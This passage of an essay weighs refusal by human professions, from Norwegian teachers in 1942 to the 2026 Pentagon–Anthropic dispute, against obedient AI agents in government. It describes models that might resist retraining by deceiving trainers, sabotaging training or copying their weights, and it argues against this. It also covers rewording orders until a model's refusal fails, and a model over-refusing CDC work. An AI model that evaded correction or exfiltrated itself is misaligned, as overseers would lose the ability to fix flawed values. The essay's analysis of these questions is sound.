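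The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain and then offered a menu of treatments that included opioids. Bloomberg News, citing court papers, reported that it went off about 230 million times between 2016 and the spring of 2019, though one patient could account for many of those alerts. Prosecutors said that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But doctors must have dismissed it nearly every time, since the sponsor projected a gain of only around 3,000 patients.

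The sponsor paid $1 million for 230 million appearances of the alert, or less than half a cent each. The price of one $15 meal would have covered about 3,500. An alert surely influences a doctor less than lunch with a sales representative, but the software made up for that by showing the alert so many times, without requiring sales visits. The alert kept running for more than two years after Purdue's payments stopped at the end of 2016.

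This is closer to a secret loyalty than to an order. The doctors never agreed to serve Purdue and could not have refused, because they did not know it had anything to do with the alert. Sceptics can fairly say that a human profession was in place the whole time and did not stop the scheme. But each prescription still needed a doctor's signature, and doctors who ignored the menu unknowingly protected their patients. If an AI agent wrote the prescriptions, the same edit would act directly on the decision to prescribe.

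### Norwegian teachers, 1942

People who think professions do protect the public usually cite Norway. Germany invaded in April 1940 and governed through a commissioner, Josef Terboven, and the Norwegian fascist Vidkun Quisling. In 1941 Terboven tried to make teachers sign a loyalty declaration. An Oslo teacher, Einar Høigård, drafted a reply rejecting it, and others copied him. As the occupiers gained control of the teachers' unions, most members resigned. DigitaltMuseum, a Norwegian museum archive, records that they set up illegal contact networks instead. That winter a list of things to refuse passed from school to school. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation, the four items were membership of Quisling's party, party propaganda in schools, orders from outside the school authorities, and any collaboration with the party's youth movement.

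Norway's teachers already had a plan when Quisling made membership of a new, party-run union compulsory on 5 February 1942. An underground group in Oslo sent out a short statement of refusal for each teacher to copy, sign with name and address, and post to the authorities. The Global Nonviolent Action Database estimates that between 8,000 and 10,000 of the 12,000 teachers did so. The government closed the schools for a month, and 200,000 parents wrote to complain.

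In March the police arrested about 1,000 male teachers. The Gestapo mistreated them to make them give in, and rumours about their fate put pressure on those outside, but very few yielded (32, by one count). In April the government sent 499 of them to do forced labour at a camp near Kirkenes, in the Arctic. Their families received the equivalent of their frozen salaries, and according to the Future of Freedom Foundation, nobody has publicly identified the source. By mid-May the department responsible had given up on its fascist teachers' organisation. The prisoners stayed in the north for months longer, and the last came home by 4 November.

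Accounts differ on the basic figures. The Barents Observer's *70 years anniversary for teachers’ resistance* reports that 12,000 of 14,000 teachers protested and more than 1,100 were arrested, while the Zinn Education Project's *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum* puts the arrests above 1,300. *Norwegian Teachers*, a May 1942 New Zealand newspaper item in Papers Past, said that only 2 percent of 15,000 teachers were co-operating, but its source was five teachers who had escaped to England. Estimates of the share who refused range from about two-thirds to 98 percent. The Barents Observer reports one death at Kirkenes, and Norwegian SciTech News' *When 1100 teachers defied Hitler — and won!* reports at least one.

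How many teachers eventually joined the union is harder to say, because the union changed what joining meant. The Barents Observer reports that the ministry had to declare the union non-political. Time described a new application form with an assurance that members would not have to spread propaganda against their conscience. When the schools reopened, the authorities automatically registered teachers as members, and the teachers repudiated the registration. Officials could therefore count nearly all teachers as members, even though the teachers themselves counted almost none.

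Letters from Finnmark, in the far north, show that both sides kept up the dispute. Ávvir's *Articles about Sami school history* (2012) quotes Lars Augestad, a teacher whom the union appointed as its county leader. In April 1942 he wrote that only union members could teach, and that he had closed a class one teacher was holding in her home. The union posted its magazine to every teacher, and many sent it back marked "Not subscriber". In December, a month after the prisoners came home, Augestad was still complaining about resistance, and the new director of schools had just asked party officials to look discreetly for disloyal teachers to dismiss. The union survived but never got the teachers to serve its purpose. The authorities never produced their new curriculum, and only a few new textbooks appeared.

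### Dutch doctors, 1941 to 1943

A similar dispute began in the Netherlands in 1941, when the German occupiers started to interfere in the Dutch medical society. Many doctors resigned and formed a secret network, Medisch Contact, which passed advice from town to town. That December the occupiers created a Chamber of Physicians, which every doctor had to join. Thousands signed letters of protest.

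The doctors then found a way to refuse. The Chamber had authority only over practising physicians, so in March 1943 about 6,200 doctors, most of the profession, announced that they were giving up the right to practise. Many taped over the word *arts*, meaning physician, on their doorplates. The doctors went on seeing patients. The police arrested about 360 of them, by the usual Dutch count, and held them at the Amersfoort camp. The main confrontation was over by that summer.

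The version best known abroad comes from Leo Alexander, an American psychiatrist who advised the prosecution at the Nuremberg doctors' trial. In a 1949 article, *Medical Science under Dictatorship*, Alexander wrote that the occupiers sent 100 doctors to concentration camps and that the profession still would not give in. Dutch histories describe something closer to a bargain. The doctors took back their titles, while the authorities released prisoners and stopped trying to enforce membership of the Chamber, which continued to exist on paper. Alexander also treated the dispute as a refusal to take the first step towards Nazi euthanasia, but the doctors' own protests were largely about professional independence and confidentiality. The doctors did keep the Chamber from governing them, but their victory was less clear-cut than Alexander suggested.

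### Why some professions held out

The three professions differed in several ways at once, so no comparison can isolate the one that mattered most.

| | German doctors, 1933 | Norwegian teachers, 1942 | Dutch doctors, 1941–43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Associations that the government took over | Secret networks, formed after mass resignations | Secret network, formed after mass resignations |
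| Ruler | Their own government | Occupier and a local ally | Occupier |
| Sympathy with the ruler | Widespread | Rare | Rare |
| Career gains from complying | Large | Small | Modest |
| Replacements | Plentiful | Scarce | Scarce |

German doctors were well organised before 1933. The Hartmannbund, an association of doctors in private practice, had campaigned hard for better conditions and against the Weimar government. When the Nazis took over such bodies, most members stayed, whereas the Norwegians and the Dutch resigned from theirs. An association's office, bank account and chairman are useful to its members, but also to anyone who wants to command them. Sharp's argument about independent organisations fits these cases well if "independent" means still independent after the ruler has tried to take control.

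Foreign occupation clearly helped the teachers resist. It let them see refusal as patriotism, and farmers gathered along the railway to sing and offer food as the prisoners' train went past. But Austria also came under foreign rule in 1938, and its doctors, many of whom welcomed the annexation, carried out the anti-Jewish measures faster than the Germans had. Sympathy with the ruler therefore seems to matter more than whether the ruler is foreign. Augestad admitted that few teachers in his district had joined the party and that most were "fighting the new", which was not true of Vienna's senior doctors.

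In Germany, career interests and sympathy with the Nazis both encouraged professionals to comply, which makes the two motives difficult to separate. A young doctor who disliked Jews and needed a post could have applied for a dismissed colleague's job for either reason, or both. Teachers in Norway had little to gain from complying, since one who joined the union only kept the job he already had and lost his colleagues' respect.

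Replacement may be the condition that AI changes most. Quisling could arrest 1,000 teachers, but he could not find 10,000 new ones, and every week of closed schools annoyed more parents. Even the Nazis faced this constraint. Weisz and Hemstreet cite the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's view that the regime excluded Jewish doctors in stages because removing them all at once would have devastated German medicine. In Vienna, an official told a meeting on the College's future that change had to be gradual for the sake of public health. The exclusion took more than five years, from April 1933 until the regime cancelled the last Jewish doctors' licences in September 1938. About two-thirds of the Jewish doctors in Germany and Austria left before the war made leaving almost impossible.

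A government that switched AI models would not have to close schools or offer the copies careers. The German case shows that a government with many supporters in a profession can take that profession over quickly. It is much weaker evidence about a government like Quisling's, which had very few. An obedient AI workforce would be most useful to a ruler with few supporters, because it would supply the compliance that Quisling failed to get from teachers. The sceptics are right that human professions are poor protection against a movement their members like, but professions have obstructed many rulers whom their members did not support.

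### What refusal achieved

In Norway, the teachers' refusal kept party doctrine largely out of the classroom. The Global Nonviolent Action Database credits the wider resistance, which reached its height with the teachers, with making Quisling abandon his plan to reorganise the whole state on fascist lines. The refusal also drew publicity abroad, where a magazine in New York and a newspaper in New Zealand reported the teachers' fight while it was still going on. In *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them*, his 1958 pamphlet on the episode, Sharp describes Quisling going to a school near Oslo in May 1942 and raging at the staff that they had destroyed everything for him. In the Netherlands, doctors won time and kept control of their own discipline.

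Neither the Norwegian teachers nor the Dutch doctors ended the occupation or stopped its worst crimes. On 26 November 1942, three weeks after the last teachers returned from Kirkenes, the ship *Donau* left Oslo with more than 500 Jews bound for Auschwitz. Norwegian police had helped to round them up. The Dutch doctors' protest of 1943 came nearly two years after the occupiers had forbidden Jewish doctors to treat non-Jewish patients. It did not slow the deportations, which took more than 100,000 people from the Netherlands. A profession can refuse only the part of a plan that needs its help, and the occupiers did not need teachers to carry out the deportations.

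These cases also became famous for reasons that make them unrepresentative. The Global Nonviolent Action Database collects campaigns, so it would never include a school where everyone signed the form and went back to work. The wartime reports came from countries at war with Germany, whose editors had every reason to print the highest figure for refusals. German medicine is an extreme example in the other direction, and historians have studied it closely because of how it ended. Nobody has recorded every occasion on which a government or company pressured a profession and how the members responded, so nobody can say what share of them held out. Quiet compliance is probably the most under-counted outcome. The pharmacologists' meeting of October 1933, for example, needed only one resolution and involved no open argument, and the society's archive no longer has the minutes.

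## The view that one model can refuse unlawful orders everywhere

Suppose that 97 percent of the ministry's 10,000 benefits officers would refuse to reject claims from one ethnic group, which is close to the highest estimate of refusal among Norway's teachers. The other 300 would obey, and if the group makes up 3 percent of claimants, they are about enough to handle its files. The minister doesn't have to win over the 9,700 who refuse. He or she can look up who belongs to the party, ask for volunteers for a new "special reviews" unit and send the files there. Germany's sterilisation programme bypassed reluctant family doctors in much the same way.

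If a model reliably refuses, every copy in every office turns the order down, so the minister has no such minority to look for and the ministry cannot promote a more obliging copy. The 200 officials in the earlier calculation protected the public because they decided separately, whereas the copies protect it by all giving the same answer, provided that answer is a refusal.

A model has to refuse much more reliably than a person, though, because the minister's staff can keep rewording the order. Suppose each wording has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through, independently of the others. Then 1,000 wordings give the minister a 63 percent chance of finding one that works, and 3,000 give a 95 percent chance. Refusing 999 times out of 1,000 would be admirable in an officer, but the staff might get past a model with the same record in an afternoon. It would help if somebody outside the minister's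 office read the logs, since the staff would find it hard to explain 3,000 attempts to phrase an illegal order.

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed the idea in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. The article considers AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following AI would be loyal to its principal, but only within the law. The article contrasts this with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but treats the law as a set of risks to its principal, and breaks it whenever the principal's likely gains outweigh the likely losses.

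The two can look alike for a long time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop would hurt him far more than the time saved would help. A ministry could watch a henchman handle a million claims correctly and learn little about how it would respond to an unlawful order that nobody was likely to discover.

People obey the law partly out of respect for it and partly out of fear for themselves. An AI henchman has neither reason. It will not trade evidence for a lighter sentence, and its principal may be able to erase its memory. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop the prisoner's medicine. This permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages.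 If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, there might be nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and some states are almost completely immune from lawsuits.

They agree with Schneier and Sanders that an imperfectly loyal human workforce is a significant safeguard against tyranny, and they think henchmen would seriously weaken it. They also expect people to want henchmen, since every legal limit makes it harder for the principal to achieve their goals. They would therefore require proof that an agent follows the law before it is used for sensitive government work. They also suggest AI chips that run only certified agents, and rules that let courts set aside directives issued by henchmen.

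The agents O'Keefe and colleagues propose would not have to obey every law. They care most about the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligent injury, and much less about jaywalking. They leave the exact list of laws open and accept that an agent may sometimes have to act when it is unsure whether the action is legal. They think their case is strongest where agents exercise government power.

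One reason for models to refuse orders based on law, rather than good values, is that people may distrust values chosen by an AI company. O'Keefe and colleagues point to Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 drew racially diverse "1943 German soldiers" because Google had tried to make its pictures more varied. Many people concluded that AI companies were building their employees' politics into their products. Laws at least come from elected representatives, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. A minister therefore has less ground to complain when an agent refuses an order by citing the ministry's own statute than when it refuses because of a technology company's values.

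### Refusing to help concentrate power

Anthropic went further than the law in the constitution it published in January 2026. Law professor Gilad Abiri quotes the relevant clause in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay for the *California Law Review*. It says Claude should not help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The clause mentions a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to violate antitrust law.

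"Illegitimate" covers more than "illegal". In Forethought's third scenario, a popular president fills the executive branch with loyal AI systems and the courts allow it. A strictly law-following agent might then go along with the president, while a model that had absorbed Anthropic's clause might not. But Anthropic decides what counts as illegitimate here. Abiri considers the constitution thoughtful and its writers serious, but objects that no public body authorised it. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a model, and only about half of the result overlapped with the company's own list.

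Abiri also doubts that voluntary principles will last. OpenAI's head had called advertising a last resort, but in January 2026 the company announced personalised ads. Anthropic is equally free to drop its power clause.

The clause may not apply to the models for which it matters most. The constitution, which is the source of the comparison with a soldier, covers general-access models, and Anthropic told *Time* magazine that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern those models. That goes slightly further than Anthropic's statement, which allows that a military model may have learned to refuse many of the same things. But Abiri suspects that no published rules apply to the military models. If so, outsiders have no published standard to test them against.

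### When the law is bad or disputed

The German family doctors who did not report their patients for sterilisation were breaking the law of July 1933. A law-following agent in their place would have reported every patient the law covered, unless it recognised a higher law that forbade this. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law sometimes permits, and sometimes requires, immoral acts. They claim only that law in a republic has more legitimacy than any other single source of values, and they do not rule out agents that also reason about ethics.

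A ruler who controls the legislature can therefore redirect law-following agents by passing a statute. This is slower and much more public than editing a system prompt, which provides some safeguard, but it need not take long. Hitler's government passed its law for purging the civil service less than ten weeks after he became chancellor.

More often, the law stays the same and people disagree about what it allows. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two ways for an agent to decide. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but an agent that acted on eccentric conclusions could disrupt the legal system. Or it could predict how a court would rule, ignoring the chance of a bribed judge. They find this more appealing, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court.

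American presidents can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through an office in the Justice Department. If agents had to accept these, a president could get them to treat an order as lawful by having lawyers write a memorandum approving it. If agents could reject the interpretations, software would be overruling an elected president on a question of law. O'Keefe and colleagues do not resolve this problem. Their preference for basic prohibitions helps somewhat, because a lawyer has less room to argue that an assassination is legal than that a surveillance programme is.

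If all the agents read the law the same way, they will also make the same mistakes. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could change how every law-following agent in the country understands a statute. The agents would all follow a mistaken ruling the same day, whereas such a ruling reaches human officials unevenly, and some will go on as before until an appeal court corrects it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country, partly because anyone who wanted to steer the agents would have reason to pressure the judges.

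Wrong refusals spread in the same way. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic then worked with the government and other companies to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious. Anthropic could fix the problem because it was free to change how the model behaved.

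### Refusing an order and resisting retraining

Whoever can train a model to refuse unlawful orders can usually train the refusal out again, perhaps within weeks. One might therefore want a model that resists such retraining. It could deceive the people retraining it, sabotage the process or copy its weights to a machine they do not control. If it succeeded, no later minister or chief executive could make it follow unlawful orders by retraining it.

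A model that can block a corrupt change can also block a necessary one. If it treated its own caution as correct, it would have resisted a repair of the kind the CDC needed. Faults are also likely. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that existing training methods often fail, and that agents with the wrong goals may deceive their developers and resist correction. A model secretly made loyal to the minister would resist just as strongly when honest engineers tried to remove that loyalty, because resistance protects whatever the model learned first, good or bad.

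Alternatively, the model can openly refuse the order but do nothing to stop people from retraining it or switching it off, like a soldier who lays down a rifle but doesn't blow up the armoury. Anthropic asks for this combination in its constitution. Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate power, but it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. People keep final authority and can correct the model if it has misread a statute.

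The protection lasts only as long as the people who control training want it to. Claude could refuse an unlawful order on Monday, and a retrained version could comply two weeks later. But to get that version, the minister would have to involve the developer, and some of its engineers would have to learn what it was for. The plan would then need the cooperation of a few people, which the AI workforce had otherwise made unnecessary, and any of them might refuse or tell others.

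A model can make such an update harder without resisting it. If engineers ask the model to write training examples for a disloyal successor, it can decline, as it would any other improper task. How much that helps depends on how much of the work the engineers could do themselves.

### The Defense Department's demand

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic give up two limits on military use of Claude, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, used dedicated versions called Claude Gov. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department told Anthropic to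 drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei wrote to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Anthropic argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei said the proposals came from knowing how the models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would betray its founding purpose.

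Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. The department also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If that was true, the two limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mainly over who should set them.

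The department's supporters also made a more practical argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote for the America First Policy Institute that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. Commanders do need to know before an operation whether the software will work. The objection is even stronger against a model with built-in refusals, because lawyers can argue over a contract for months before anyone is in danger, but a model might refuse in the middle of a mission and might be wrong to do so.

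The demand covered only lawful uses, so a law-following AI would have met it, at least on paper. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would therefore not have given Anthropic grounds to refuse. Anthropic wanted its limit on surveillance because the law might allow too much of it.

### The designation and the war

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, the department would treat Claude as a danger to the armed forces, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, Hegseth might treat Claude as essential to the armed forces and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to comply.

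Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. Trump accused the company of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Abiri notes that no American company had received the designation before, and that the government had usually reserved it for foreign adversaries.

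American forces used Claude in their attack on Iran on 28 February. By several accounts, it was the main AI tool of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. It ran inside Maven, an intelligence platform built by Palantir, and helped with assessments, target identification and battle simulations. Abiri writes that the military kept using Claude after the ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

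*Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That period ended on 2 September. The work was apparently unfinished three weeks later, when *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that a new ruling let the Pentagon continue removing the products.

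### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, had given it no proper chance to respond first, and had no sound basis for the designation. By then the government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic kept secret access to models it had already delivered. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

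Lin did not believe that officials really feared sabotage. Immediately after the ban, the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic and told it "we are very close here". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also held that the department was free to choose another supplier, but could not punish Anthropic by trying to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

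The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing in April to suspend it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the department obtains vital AI technology "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September.

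On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

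The September ruling discourages developers from training military models to refuse unlawful orders. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, Huamani reports, that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considered authorised and necessary. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders would fit that description if the model then refused an order that the department considered authorised. While the ruling stands, the department has a reason to exclude any developer that trains in such refusals without the department's agreement.

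### One firm to press

The two limits on the department's models were contract terms, so this dispute did not depend on any copy of Claude refusing anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the terms and could not directly see how the department used its model. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. An officer who broke the terms might have put Anthropic's contract at issue, but the terms would not have stopped the software.

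The refusal therefore came from the supplier, so Hegseth could try to change all of the department's copies by pressuring one company, which he did with a meeting and a deadline three days later. Hegseth pointed to other vendors, whereas Quisling had no replacements for Norway's teachers. Replacing Claude turned out to be slow, which gave Anthropic a little of the protection that the teachers had from their scarcity. But the military kept using Claude in the meantime, so the refusal did not interrupt its work as closed schools had interrupted Quisling's.

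A company can also withstand pressure that a teacher cannot, and it can get help that no prisoner at Kirkenes had. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, yet it could still afford to sue the government twice. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did retired senior officers and 149 former judges.

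Abiri credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company had, but objects that such a question should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". If Amodei had accepted the clause on 26 February, both limits would have stopped applying to the department's use of Claude without anyone retraining a model. A refusal trained into the weights would have taken longer to remove, but Hegseth could have demanded its removal at the same meeting.

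## The view that elected leaders should be able to redirect government quickly

Hegseth's objection to a supplier having a veto over the armed forces resembles a much older complaint that unelected officials can obstruct elected governments. Voters elect a president or a parliament partly to change what the government does, but nobody elects the 10,000 officers in a benefits ministry. If those officers stall a lawful policy because they dislike it, they overrule the voters, who cannot remove them. People who hold this view therefore think it is an advantage that a new government could redirect AI agents in a day.

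In the early 1940s, the political scientists Herman Finer and Carl Friedrich argued about how closely elected representatives should direct officials. Finer wanted representatives to give direction in as much detail as was technically feasible. Friedrich thought modern government was too complicated for that, and wanted officials to answer to professional standards and public feeling as well. An AI agent that reads the minister's guidance before deciding each claim would make far more detailed direction feasible than Finer could have expected. That weakens Friedrich's practical objection, but not his point about professional standards.

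AI agents could also apply a new policy more evenly than human officials. Few voters would have approved of how the Dutch grant officers used their discretion when they gave a young woman less because she could sew.

James Rogan, a former US diplomat, applied the argument to AI in the Washington Examiner's *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state*. He wrote that Trump could use AI to cut the federal workforce and ensure that the remaining officials carry out the policies of "the President and his successors". He would use the savings to pay those officials much more. His first example of a bureaucracy failing the nation is the intelligence on Iraqi weapons, but he thinks the agencies told President George W. Bush what Bush wanted to hear, a problem that more loyalty would hardly have fixed.

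### The American changes of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has given similar reasons for making senior officials easier to dismiss. In his executive order of 3 June 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, Trump called the power to remove such officials for misconduct or poor performance "essential to protecting democratic self-government by an elected President". He added that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct.

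Schedule Policy/Career is a category for career posts that influence policy. Trump created it in 2020 under the name Schedule F, Joe Biden abolished it in 2021, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued the detailed rule in February 2026. Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* quotes the rule's aim of quickly removing staff who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". Vinnie Vernuccio, who worked on Trump's first transition, told Kornfield and Natanson in *Trump accelerates push to reward loyalty in federal workforce* that career staff "could throw sand in the gears for policies they don't like".

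The June order moved about 8,000 people, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration had first expected. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions. They included 137 at the White House Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 staff, but only 81 at the Department of Agriculture, which has over 74,000. Bednar suspects that the administration started small to win in court and will add more posts later. Wagner (2026), in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions*, reported that agencies were advertising further jobs in the category by August.

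The jobs on the list matter more than their number. The Partnership for Public Service's *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* reports that they include lawyers who determine whether an agency's actions are legal. These lawyers are best placed to tell a minister that an order is unlawful. Staff in the new category can no longer appeal a dismissal to an independent body, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will*. Retaliation against whistleblowers remains illegal, but the employing agency will now enforce the ban instead of the separate Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026). An official who reports an unlawful order may therefore have to seek protection from the agency that gave it.

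Several unions and campaign groups have sued. In the Government Accountability Project's case in Washington, the judge had not granted any relief or ruled on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*.

The administration has had less success with its broader claim that Article II of the Constitution lets it dismiss career staff whatever the civil service statutes require. Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York, received an email on 16 July 2025 dismissing her on that basis. Furman (2026) explains in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* that Congress allows the removal of such prosecutors only for cause, after notice and a chance to respond. On 26 October 2026 he ruled that the attorney general could not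 fire such a prosecutor without cause, and that Article II did not change this, as Bednar (2026) summarised in *Can the Attorney General Remove Assistant U.S. Attorneys at Will?*. The Justice Department plans to appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ defends Maurene Comey's firing; Judge Furman rules it unlawful* (2026).

Other courts are still considering the question. In June, a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a case about similar firings, a step that Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026) describes as unusual. On 4 December, Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that another challenge could go ahead. If the administration wins, a president might use the same argument against a statute that restricts how the White House instructs an agency's AI agents.

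The administration also tried to influence whom agencies hired. It asked applicants for most federal jobs to explain how they would advance the president's executive orders. An OPM official told Kornfield and Natanson that nobody would score the answers. AFGE, a federal employees' union, sued. According to its litigation tracker, a judge blocked the question nationwide on 11 September 2026, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and OPM replaced it.

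Changing a human workforce in this way is slow and rough. Baehler (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration and the US Federal Government Workforce, One Year in* that 322,000 people left the federal government in 2025 and 102,000 joined. The foreign aid agency lost 92 percent of its staff, while the Department of Homeland Security lost 1 percent. Supporters of AI could fairly say that editing a model's instructions would have been kinder and left the agencies able to do their work.

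### A bureaucracy that nobody can fire

Some of the same people worry that automation will make government harder to control. The Washington Examiner's September 2026 opinion article *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* accepts that the bureaucracy is slow and unaccountable, but warns that agencies are automating it faster than most people realise.

OMB's latest inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of 105 percent, but Sanders and Schneier (2026) put it at 70 percent in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, which implies an earlier list of about 2,100. Agencies had deployed or piloted about half of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*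 (2026).

Agencies put 445 of the uses in the high-impact category, which is for AI that can influence decisions affecting people legally or materially. According to the Washington Examiner's figures, 384 of these are in three departments, Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security. The inventory does not measure how many decisions AI makes, since one entry might be a little-used chatbot and another might affect every veteran's claim. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report ordinary commercial software in bulk.

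A president can dismiss an official who keeps rejecting valid claims. If an AI system rejects them, the agency can blame the supplier, and the supplier can blame the agency's instructions. The system may also be hard to replace, especially if the staff who used to do the work have left. The military, for example, kept using Claude after Trump's ban. A government may therefore be unable to get rid of an AI workforce even if it can easily redirect it.

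### Duties to the law and to the next government

Baehler replies to the administration that officials do not work only for the president. Trump's 2025 order requires staff in the new category to "faithfully implement administration policies". The Constitution also uses the word "faithfully", but it requires the president to see that "the Laws" are faithfully executed, and laws stay in force under later presidents until Congress changes them. Career staff take an oath to the Constitution, and part of their job is to tell a new administration what it can do under existing law.

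Government lawyers also have duties to courts. Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer, told a judge he was frustrated that he could not get important facts about his own case. The department fired him for advocacy that was not "zealous" enough. An AI agent instructed to put the department's position first might never have mentioned the problem.

Congress is also elected, so an official who refuses to spend money in violation of a statute may be obeying one set of elected politicians instead of another. The democratic case for letting leaders redirect government quickly is therefore strongest where the president and the legislature agree, and much weaker where a president wants to use a statute against its purpose.

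Rogan's phrase "and his successors" implies more than it seems to, because a workforce that carries out one president's programme in a day will carry out an opponent's just as fast. Schneier and Sanders warn that this raises the stakes of every change of government. Families who plan around a benefit could find the rules reversed after each election. Career officials, who usually outlast a president, would slow such reversals. The agents would also carry out an unlawful order unless someone had trained them to refuse.

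### Three changes to a queue

Suppose 100,000 people are waiting for a disability benefit. AI agents do the paperwork, but each claimant must see a nurse, and the ministry has 10,000 appointments a week. If it sees people in the order they applied, the last person waits ten weeks and the average wait is five. Ranking the claims differently changes how long each person waits but cannot shorten the average.

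In the first version, parliament passes a law that puts families with disabled children first, and the ministry publishes the new ranking. If the agents apply the law at once, these 20,000 families wait one week on average and everyone else waits six. If the ministry spends ten weeks retraining human officers, it will clear the whole backlog in the old order before the retraining ends, and the law will not help any of these families. This version is the strongest one for the democratic argument, and reluctance among officers would only have done harm.

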